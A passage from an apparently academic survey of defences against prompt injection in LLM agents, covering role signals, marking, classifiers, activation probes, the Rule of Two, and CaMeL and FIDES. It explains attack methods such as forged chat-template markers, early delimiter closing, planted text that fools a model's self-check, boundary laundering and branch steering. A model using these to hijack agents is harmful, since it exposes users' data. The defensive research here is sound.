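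More training data reduced this shortcut too. Wang and colleagues doubt that such repairs will ever end, because someone has to find each new shortcut before it can be fixed. They suspect that role markers are too weak a signal, because a marker appears only once, at the edge of a message, and markers are rare in the ordinary text used for the model's earlier training.

### Marking every token

Several designs attach a message's role to each of its tokens. The application tracks which text came from a tool, so it can supply the role directly. A stranger who writes an email can imitate a role marker but can't change the role that the application attaches to the email's tokens.

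Wang and colleagues did this with position numbers. If the last system token has position k, the first user token normally gets k + 1. They give it

position = k + 1 + d,

with d set to 256 or 512, and number the rest of the user's message in order from there. If the system message ends at position 8 and d is 512, the user's message starts at 521. Words within a message keep their usual distances from one another, but a wide gap separates the two speakers. The table shows the share of attacks that two models resisted after training on the first dataset, without swapped examples:

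| Attack set | Llama, normal positions | Llama, gap | Gemma, normal positions | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust, extracting a secret | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| TensorTrust, forcing a reply | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap also reduced the models' dependence on what came first, and accuracy on ordinary password checks fell by only one or two points on Llama. Training the markers to be more distinctive achieved much less, raising Llama's score on secret extraction from 33% to 35%. The gap is far from a solution, since nearly two-thirds of the attempts to force a reply still worked on Llama. The experiments also used only two messages, whereas an agent's conversation may contain dozens from several roles.

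*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a learned vector for the role to the vector of each token:

x_m = E_Tok[t_m] + E_Seg[h_m].

Here t_m is the m-th token, E_Tok is the model's usual table of token vectors, and E_Seg is a second, very small table with one entry for each level of the hierarchy. The level h_m is a number from 0 to 3 that the application supplies. The model learns the entries in E_Seg during its training as an assistant. The word "send" would then have a different input vector in the user's request than in a stranger's email. Wang and colleagues call the design's results on standard attack tests strong, but point out that such tests can't show whether a model has learned to distinguish roles.

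*ASIDE* (2025) uses a rotation where the previous design uses addition. An instruction token keeps its usual vector, and a data token gets

x_m = R · E_Tok[t_m],

where R is a fixed rotation. Rotation changes the direction of a vector but not its length, and it preserves the angles between data tokens. The relationships among words in an email therefore survive, while the whole email points in a different direction from the instructions.

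*Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) goes further by replacing the single sequence with a separate stream of tokens for each role. The model can attend to all the streams as it writes. A token's stream identifies its role, so the design needs no formula to add that information. A model with one sequence can't read new input while it is thinking or writing, and the streams are mainly meant to remove that limit rather than to improve security.

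Studies of the role vectors, the position gaps and the separate streams all report better resistance to prompt injection, but Edelman and colleagues object that none tested injections with forged reserved tokens. (They don't discuss ASIDE.) The missing test matters because a reliable role signal helps only if the model uses it. A model trained without forgeries could go on following the reserved tokens, and an email with forged ones may be the first case in which the tokens and the role signal conflict.

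### Training against one cue at a time

Edelman and colleagues built a small network by hand to show that a model could attribute every ordinary message correctly and still trust forged markers. They also trained a two-layer network from scratch to see which rule it would learn. Its training conversations consisted of random tokens, with different frequencies in user and tool messages, so that content alone could suggest the speaker. The assistant's replies followed one pattern after a user message and another after a tool message, so the researchers could tell which role the network had assigned to a message by checking which pattern its next prediction resembled.

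Training had three stages that imitate how a real model is trained. In the first, 90% of the documents had no markers, and the rest had markers made of ordinary tokens, like the fragments of formatted dialogue on the web. In the second, every message had reserved markers and content that matched its role. In the third, half the documents contained a message with content that fit a different role, and the network learned to respond according to the message's true role. This stage corresponds to training a model to ignore commands in tool output that only sound as if they came from a user.

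After the second stage, the network handled ordinary conversations almost perfectly and ignored forged markers, but user-like content in a tool message caused errors. After the third stage, misleading content no longer caused errors, but forged markers did. An attack that combined the two worked throughout, becoming only slightly less effective. The network's attention, which shows which earlier tokens most influence a prediction, had shifted from the content of the message to the latest role name after a marker. The network did not distinguish real markers from forged ones, because nothing in the second or third stage had required it to.

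A two-layer network trained on random tokens can only suggest what large models do, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in Qwen3.5-27B. They used their "Who Said What" test, in which the unmodified model had failed on both kinds of misleading cue. They fine-tuned one copy on misleading content and another on forged markers, then tested both on attacks that neither had seen. The figures are the share of correct answers:

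| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to resist the kind of attack it had trained on, including new versions of it, but almost none of that resistance carried over to the other kind. The copy trained on misleading content remained completely vulnerable to imitations of Qwen's own template, the format an attacker who knew the model would choose. These results come from asking the copies about the source, and the researchers didn't test whether the fine-tuned copies would also act differently as agents.

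This helps explain why current models can resist many planted commands and still accept a forged user message. If developers trained a model against commands in tool output and measured progress with the same kind of attack, they would see steady improvement even while forged markers continued to work.

The last column is more encouraging, because the copy trained on other forged formats recognized an imitation of Qwen's template that it had never seen. Training on both kinds of attack might cover both, but the Qwen experiment didn't test this. StruQ had earlier trained much smaller models on a mix of examples, some with planted instructions and others with fake markers, and those models resisted nearly all the handwritten attacks of either kind. The strongest automated search still succeeded more than half the time. Edelman and colleagues expect that developers may eventually train models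 to resist the attacks they describe, but consider this a brittle solution, since adding more cases to the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to rely on the real markers.

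## Marking and detecting untrusted text

A company that builds an assistant on someone else's model usually can't retrain the model, but its application handles every tool result before the model reads it. The application can clean the text, mark it as untrusted, or run a detector over it. Whoever runs the model can also inspect its activations while it reads the text.

### Cleaning

Cleaning removes or alters strings that look like role markers, so it can stop imitations even if they never contained a reserved token. The tokenizer repair that Zhan and colleagues propose turns reserved tokens into ordinary ones but leaves the characters unchanged.

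The simplest cleaner searches for a pattern. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) considers pattern search for an agent that analyzes compiled programs, where attack strings contain imitation system tokens in angle brackets. The paper compares the search with input checks on a database, where a phone number field should accept only digits and hyphens. But people can write anything in an email, so a cleaner for email must list what it forbids instead of what it allows. Chang and colleagues got past such lists with small random changes to the markers.

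Another method, escaping, replaces the characters that markers are made of with codes. Rashidi (2026) tested it in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, using Handlebars, a program that many developers use to insert text into prompts. By default, Handlebars escapes the characters that have a special meaning in web pages, which include angle brackets but not colons, square brackets or heading signs. The documentation describes this setting as the safe choice, which is true for web pages. In prompts, however, it completely blocks only three of the six marker formats Rashidi examined. It partly blocks one and has no effect on the other two.

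Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four models, with and without escaping. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, showed the effect most clearly. Imitations of Llama 3's format got it to abandon its task in 56% of trials without escaping and 12% with it. For the two formats that escaping doesn't alter, the attack success rate stayed at 100% and about 88%. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all the attacks in both conditions. Rashidi put the whole prompt, including the developer's rules, into a single user message, so the genuine markers were ordinary text too. Forgeries would have less of an advantage in an application that uses the model's own chat template.

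Both methods damage legitimate text. Escaping turns the comparison `a < b` in a program into `a &lt; b`, and a coding assistant that copies this into a file will break the program. Deletion is worse for documentation about chat formats, because the markers are the subject. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, models could answer almost no questions about markers after a filter had deleted them. Escaping preserves the information, and the application can reverse it before saving a file. Cleaning causes fewer problems for an email assistant than for a coding assistant, because emails rarely mention role markers.

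*SPILLWAY* (2026) combines cleaning with separate rules about targets, such as addresses and changes of payee. No attack succeeded in its twelve main test settings. On two further sets of banking attacks, which were not used to write the rules, at most 1.4% succeeded, and the agent completed 44.4% of the user's tasks. These results are for the whole system, so cleaning may account for only part of the protection.

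### Marking

An application can also leave the wording alone and make untrusted text look different. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed three ways to do this. In each, the system message explains the change and tells the model never to obey instructions in text that has it. These are the results for one sentence from an email:

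| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No marking | `The report is due on Friday.` |
| Delimiters | `<<The report is due on Friday.>>` |
| A mark between words | `The^report^is^due^on^Friday.` |
| Encoding in base64 | `VGhlIHJlcG9ydCBpcyBkdWUgb24gRnJpZGF5Lg==` |

Delimiters mark only the edges of the text, while the other two methods change it throughout. Base64 is a standard way to write any data with 64 common characters, and large models can read it without a decoding program.

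Hines and colleagues planted an instruction in each of 1,000 artificial documents, telling the model to reply with a single keyword. Their results are dated, since the newest model they used was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. When GPT-3.5 summarized the documents, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time, and a warning in the system message barely helped. Putting delimiters around the documents roughly halved the rate. Inserting a mark between words lowered it to 3.1%, and encoding the documents in base64 lowered it to 0.0%. Marks between words didn't reduce accuracy on four standard language tests, but they don't suit material such as code. Base64 badly reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy but had little effect on GPT-4's.

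In these figures, an attack counts as successful only if the model printed the keyword instead of a summary, and as a failure if it printed both. Fisher later found that models follow instructions to add something to their answer far more often than instructions to replace it, so the strict count leaves out the easier attack. Hines and colleagues say that a looser count showed the same trends.

They advise against delimiters because an attacker who learns what they are can close the quoted text early. They recommend choosing the mark at random for each request. If the application picks k characters from a set of N, an attacker's chance of guessing the mark is

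1 / N^k,

or about one in 312 million for five characters from a set of 50. The encoding needs care too. With a simple letter-substitution cipher, an attacker could write nonsense that the application itself would turn into a readable order. Base64 doesn't give the attacker that control.

Most later tests have used delimiters, the method Hines and colleagues recommended least. Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, tested the delimiters built into AgentDojo on four models from 2024 and 2025, with 512 runs per model in each condition:

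| Model | No defence | Delimiters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.2% | 7.2% |

The increase on GPT-4o-mini is about 17 extra successes, which could be chance, and there was nothing to improve on GPT-5-mini. *aiAuthZ* (2026) also found no benefit on two models from 2026. Neither model obeyed any of 20 planted instructions without a defence, and one obeyed two with AgentDojo's spotlighting. These samples are too small to show that delimiters do harm, but the results give little reason to rely on them.

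Random delimiters are impractical for an attacker to guess. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes a version for command-line agents that uses a new marker of twelve random characters for each run, drawn from about 280 trillion possibilities. The model still has to follow the rule about what the markers mean, and no choice of marker can ensure that. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose the marking is reversible, so that two different texts never look the same once marked. For any model that obeys a planted instruction in plain text, there is a possible model that obeys the marked version in the same way. The proof doesn't show how likely real models are to behave like this, but it means that any guarantee has to come from the model and not the marking.

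Nobody fully understands why marking helps when it does. Hines and colleagues thought it made the boundary between trusted and untrusted text more obvious, but said they lacked a clear explanation. Google tried a variant for its Gemini assistant that inserts a control token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body:

> The repo · rt is du · e on Fri · day.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that this works mainly because it breaks up the tokens of phrases that trigger obedience. If so, the model may obey less often only because the phrases no longer look like commands, and not because it has learned where the text came from.

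### Classifiers that look for instructions

A prompt injection classifier is usually a small, separate model that scores the text of a tool output from 0 to 1. Some classifiers also take the user's request or a label for the text's source as input. If the score is above a threshold, the application flags the output, then either drops it or stops and asks a person.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that set off an alarm, and its detection rate is the share of malicious outputs that do. Raising the alarm threshold lowers both rates.

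*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured them for fifteen classifiers. To get outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo task without a language model. Liu then planted attacks in the same environments, replayed the calls, and labeled every output that had changed as malicious. In a second benchmark, τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, Liu put the attacks in product names. A third, BIPIA, plants instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. The table shows seven of the classifiers. The first two columns of figures use each classifier's normal threshold, and the last three use a threshold that gives 1% false positives on the relevant benchmark.

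| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
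| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard has the best BIPIA score but catches only about one in fifty AgentDojo attacks. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs and most of the InjecAgent instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench, though the latter appeared as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing instructions it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing new ones, so training on the instructions didn't help. Horizon-Labs trained on text formatted like tool output and did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training data that could be checked.

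The false alarms often have nothing to do with instructions. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a short confirmation that a tool returned after an assistant changed a user's password. It also flagged 24.6% of passages from ordinary README files, but only 5.6% after Liu removed the tables, badges and links. Language causes errors too. Two common classifiers that Rassul and Rashid tested on Kurdish and Arabic text flagged nearly all the harmless content.

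False alarms also add up over a task, because one is enough to block it. If each harmless tool output has an independent 1% chance of triggering an alarm, a task with 30 tool calls has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99³⁰).

Instructions to do an unrelated but harmless task were the hardest BIPIA attacks for the classifiers to catch. PIGuard caught 93% of these, but no other method caught more than 39%. Liu also gave two general models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the user's request and the tool output, and asked whether the output was meant to get the assistant to do something the user hadn't requested. The models caught 54–78% of attacks on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best classifiers.

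Liu's detection rates are optimistic because the attacks were fixed and Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used in the test. The attacks also included no plain false statements, which detectors that look for instructions tend to miss, as the tests of CorruptRAG showed.

### Comparing the model's role with the true one

Edelman and colleagues built a detector only for role spoofing, which makes the problem much easier. The application can identify an email as tool output. If the model treats part of that email as the user's words, that is an error, whether or not the text looks suspicious.

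The researchers first tried to detect forged text by asking the model where it came from. After each conversation, the user quoted a passage from a tool output and asked whether the user had sent it. On 1,000 conversations with forged passages and 1,000 clean ones, both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B gave the wrong source for every forged passage and for no clean one. The researchers then added a sentence to the planted text that told the model how to answer questions about sources. Detection fell from 100% to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen. The attacker can influence the answer because the model answering the question has also read the attacker's text. Asking about every passage would also take a lot of computing.

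Their second detector is a role probe that reads the activations directly. Ye and colleagues had trained such probes on single messages to study models. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on whole conversations, with user, assistant and tool turns in a plausible order but filled with random tokens. Half of each conversation's training examples were tokens from tool messages, and the rest came from user and assistant messages. The training data contains no attacks, and because random tokens have no style or meaning, the probe can learn only from the structure of the conversation.

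In use, the probe scores every token in a tool output for how strongly the model treats it as something other than tool text. The alarm is based on the highest score, because an attacker could lower an average by hiding a forged message in a long harmless document.

The researchers dropped attacks that failed against the model in all eight tries, then ran the test on 2,156 clean runs and several thousand with attacks. On both models, the role probe caught more than 99% of the attacks without a false alarm. Other probes, trained on real injections, did worse at every false positive rate from 0% to 1%. The role probe also caught every attack that contained instructions for the model on how to answer questions about sources.

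Zero false alarms in 2,156 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.14%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also calculated these results from the test data without fixing a threshold beforehand. The method needs the model's activations, so customers of a closed model can't add it.

The larger limitation is that the probe is designed to detect only mismatches between the role the model assigns to text and the text's true role. If an email openly comes from a stranger, and the model correctly treats it as tool output but does what it says anyway, there is no mismatch for the probe to detect. The probe would miss a false address for the accountant for the same reason.

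### Anthropic's probes

Anthropic runs probes in many of its products. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the probes check what a tool returns before the model can act on it, and raise an alarm if any of it resembles a planted instruction. Edelman and colleagues describe them as linear probes, like their own, but Anthropic's probes look for instructions rather than a mistaken role. In principle, they can therefore catch a command that the model has correctly attributed to a tool.

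To test coding agents, Anthropic used an automated attacker that had practiced on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. It made 200 attempts per scenario. For computer use, the attacker worked on 14 scenarios in which the model operates a graphical screen. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned first:

| Model | Coding, no probes | Coding, probes | Computer use, no probes | Computer use, probes |
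|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% |

In coding, probes reduced the attack success rate by about 70% on three of the models but hardly changed it on Mythos 5. In computer use, attacks succeeded most often on Opus 4.8, where probes prevented only about a quarter of the successes. With 200 attempts, the attacker still broke 4 of the 40 coding scenarios on Opus 5 with probes, compared with 13 without them. Most of the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 comes from the models themselves.

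Some products also offer an auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.70% of the time without safeguards and never with auto mode. The test doesn't show how much of that reduction came from the probes. Anthropic gives no false positive rate with any of these figures, so they don't show how often the probes flag harmless tool results.

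### What an alarm is worth

The false positive rate matters so much because attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant receives a million tool outputs, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. Then

true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95,

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, fewer than one in a hundred, and the detector misses five attacks. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%. Showing that a detector has a rate this low would require testing it on more than 30,000 clean outputs without a false alarm. Edelman and colleagues' test can't rule out a rate of 0.14%, which would still produce about 1,400 false alarms. If attacks were more common, at one output in a hundred, about half of the original detector's alarms would be real.

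With a detector like this, automatic blocking would stop 95 attacks and withhold 9,999 harmless emails, pages and files. That may be acceptable if the assistant can do without a page or fetch another one, but not if the user asked about the blocked email. Asking the user before blocking avoids withholding harmless content, but the user would have to answer about 106 questions for each real attack detected.

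Asking only when a risky action follows a flagged output reduces needless questions. Suppose the application asks only if the model tries to send a file to a new recipient after a flagged output, and this happens after one in 200 false alarms. The false alarms then lead to about 50 questions. If all 95 detected attacks lead to such an attempt, about two thirds of the questions concern real attacks. An attacker with another goal, such as changing a calendar entry, wouldn't trigger a question.

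Logging a suspected attack interrupts nobody, so a detector that only logs can use a lower threshold and catch more attacks. But by the time someone reads the log, the assistant has already sent the March report to the attacker. The log can still help the company find the email that caused this and check which other users' assistants have read it.

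## Limiting what injected text can cause

Some attacks get past both training and detection, so a developer also has to plan for a model that follows instructions in an attacker's email. Ordinary code in the application still controls which tools the model can call, what text it reads and whether a requested call runs. Persuasive wording has no effect on that code, so a developer can use it to rule out some harmful actions even if the model follows every injected instruction.

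### Least privilege and the Rule of Two

Least privilege is an old rule of computer security that gives a program only the access its task requires. An assistant that only summarizes mail doesn't need a tool for sending it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorized to do there. For example, a message to an attacker and a message to the user's accountant would both come from the user's own account, so the mail server would normally accept both.

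Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of least privilege in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Before the agent starts, a model picks the tools that the task needs, and the application disables the rest. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, this cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. This method can't remove a tool that the user's task and the attack both need, such as the one that sends the March report.

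Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test for a whole agent. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

To steal data through an injection, an attacker needs an agent that reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send that data out. The email assistant has all three properties, since it reads strangers' mail and can open and send the March report. Meta describes several ways to remove one property from a similar assistant. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, work in a test environment without private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent's properties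 can also change during a task. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta recommends human approval or another reliable check.

The rule is easy to apply because it ignores the details of each action, but this also makes it coarse. An agent without access to private data can still post a false message. A trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email that contains planted text. Meta says the rule doesn't cover lesser harms such as misinformation in the agent's answers, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

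### Design patterns

An application can also allow all three properties but control how untrusted text affects the agent's actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. The guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

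| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed set of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if it arrives in tool output |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
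| Dual LLM | A model with tools plans the work, and a model without tools reads the untrusted text | Change the values that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | Change values inside the program |
| Context-minimization | The application deletes the user's request once the model has acted on it | Act through tool output, which stays in the context |

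Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but could have done the same by submitting a real invoice. RobustRAG similarly answers from each retrieved passage separately.

The most restrictive patterns are also the least useful. An action-selector is immune to planted emails, but it wouldn't work for the email assistant, which has to read the mail it finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model, and they recommend building agents that do less.

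### CaMeL

CaMeL is the best-known code-then-execute design. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees any tool output. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores that model's answer in a variable, together with a record of where the answer came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the developer's policies, which are short Python functions that allow or forbid the call.

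Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he asked for, and adds that the details are in the meeting notes. The planning model might write:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
title = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = find_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
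```

An attacker who can edit the notes might add an instruction to forward the whole inbox. The quarantined model would read the instruction but has no tool for carrying it out. The program has no line that forwards the inbox, and the quarantined model can't add one even if it treats the instruction as legitimate.

The attacker does better by simply replacing Bob's address with ATTACKER ADDRESS. The program already sends a document to whatever address it finds in the notes, so the attack needs no new line. Separating the two models does nothing to stop it, and everything depends on the policy. At the last line, the interpreter has this record:

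| Argument | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| to | ATTACKER ADDRESS | Meeting notes, through the quarantined model |
| attachment | The document | The user's files, selected by a title from the notes |

A developer could require that a recipient's address come from the user or the user's contacts, or belong to someone who already has permission to read the attachment. ATTACKER ADDRESS meets neither condition, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user. The rule doesn't depend on whether the address looks suspicious, but it would also block a genuine change of address.

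### Information-flow labels

CaMeL's record of sources is a form of information-flow control, an idea that dates from at least the 1970s. Every piece of data has a label. A value computed from several inputs takes the least trusted label among them:

label(output) = untrusted if any input is untrusted, and trusted otherwise.

Labels can also protect privacy by listing who may read each piece of data. Someone may read a combined text only if they may read all its parts:

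readers(output) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ …

If the user, Bob and the accountant are allowed to read a report, but only the user and Bob are allowed to read an email, then a summary of the report and the email may go only to the user and Bob.

A policy then sets the minimum label for each action. Costa and colleagues give two basic examples. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The second allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read everything in it. The second rule alone wouldn't stop an injection from triggering a message, but it would limit what that message could reveal.

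Trust labels are hard to track through a language model because any word in its context may have influenced its output. The cautious solution is to give the output the least trusted label in the context. But then an ordinary agent can't take a consequential action once it has read a single email.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids much of this problem by hiding untrusted text from the planning model. When a tool returns data less trusted than the current context, the application stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass that name to another tool or have a quarantined model process the contents, while its own context remains trusted. Policies can set different rules for each argument of a tool call, such as requiring a message's recipient to be trusted but allowing untrusted text in its body. Unlike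 CaMeL, which writes its whole program in advance, FIDES chooses one action at a time and can respond to trusted results.

FIDES can also show the planning model a small, fixed amount of untrusted information. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. A quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planning model has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable, then passes the variable to the calendar tool. An attacker can affect the answer, but a single yes or no cannot contain an instruction. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it.

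These are the results of those tests with GPT-4o. The task columns show the share of user tasks that the agent completed when nobody attacked:

| Design | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
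| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with policies. Some of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. On the travel tasks, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

The zero in the attack column depends on how Costa and colleagues labeled the data and counted successful attacks. They labeled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company labeling its own data won't know in advance where attacks will appear. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies. The researchers reviewed such cases by hand and excluded attacks that AgentDojo had scored incorrectly, actions that the policy permitted, and attacks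 that changed some text without changing what the agent did.

### The cost in completed tasks

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but even with no attack present, the agent completed only 29 of 97 user tasks (29.9%). The rate was about the same under attack (31.0%), as one would expect from a program that ignores planted commands. SecureClaw is a competing design, and its developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup, so another implementation might complete more tasks. But *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off when it compared ten defences on five models, using attacks refined against each protected agent. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the models.

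CaMeL may interfere less with task completion as models improve. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it on industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent divides among specialized ones. It lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points on the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data, so it couldn't add a step when a tool result showed that the task needed one. The planning model also had to know the exact format of every tool's output in advance, so the researchers first added those formats to the tool descriptions.

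Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-5.5 never succeeded in their version of AgentDojo, even without CaMeL, so the benchmark could show only the drawbacks of adding CaMeL to that model. They warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is safe, because stronger attacks designed for each model have succeeded against every leading model researchers have tested.

### Attacks on these designs

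CaMeL protects one agent, but companies often build systems in which a coordinating agent delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system with three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent correctly handled this text as data in a variable. The coordinator's program then inserted the variable into a sentence asking a third agent to notify Julie. The third agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planning model treated the planted instruction as trusted text and added a line of code that emailed the data.

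Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. In their tests on AgentDojo tasks, it explained every attack that still succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately, though these were only 0.2% of cases on average. Their fix gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks tool output from the instruction input and passes the labels along with the data. With this fix, no attack succeeded, but performance on the maintenance tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average.

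Labels can also miss an influence within a single program. Suppose a program sends a report to one of two people the user has named, depending on what an email says. Both names come from the user, so a tracker that follows only the data will label the chosen name as trusted, even though a stranger's email determined the choice. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that such labels aren't sufficient for every plan, but it doesn't model CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks these choices. Peters-Gill and colleagues, citing *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can still miss some of these dependencies, particularly when they involve a branch the program doesn't take.

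An attacker can influence more choices when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a complete plan without seeing the screen. Each plan had to cover every possible situation, such as a pop-up or a failed click, so the average one had about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest ordinary agents.

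It also stopped planted commands, but an attacker could still choose among the branches, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but it offers little protection here because it can't judge a click from its position on the screen without knowing what is there.

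Policies can also be too weak to stop an attack. *A2M* (2026) tested a defence modelled on FIDES against malicious tools connected through MCP. With GLM-4.6, three kinds of attack still succeeded in 11% to 23% of cases. The result covers only one model and one set of policies, but it shows that labels alone don't guarantee the perfect scores reported on AgentDojo.

### Harm within the rules

Even a perfect interpreter cannot stop some attacks, because a permitted action can contain false values. Suppose the policy allows sending a file to Bob's real address, but the attacker has changed the document title given in the meeting notes. Bob then receives the wrong file, and if he has permission to read it, no privacy rule blocks the action. A false fact from a retrieved passage can enter a permitted message in the same way.

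This weakness is inherent in summaries. Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarizes three emails and sends the result to a colleague. One of the emails could contain an instruction for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. A policy could require the message body to be trusted, but then the assistant could never send a summary of anyone's mail.

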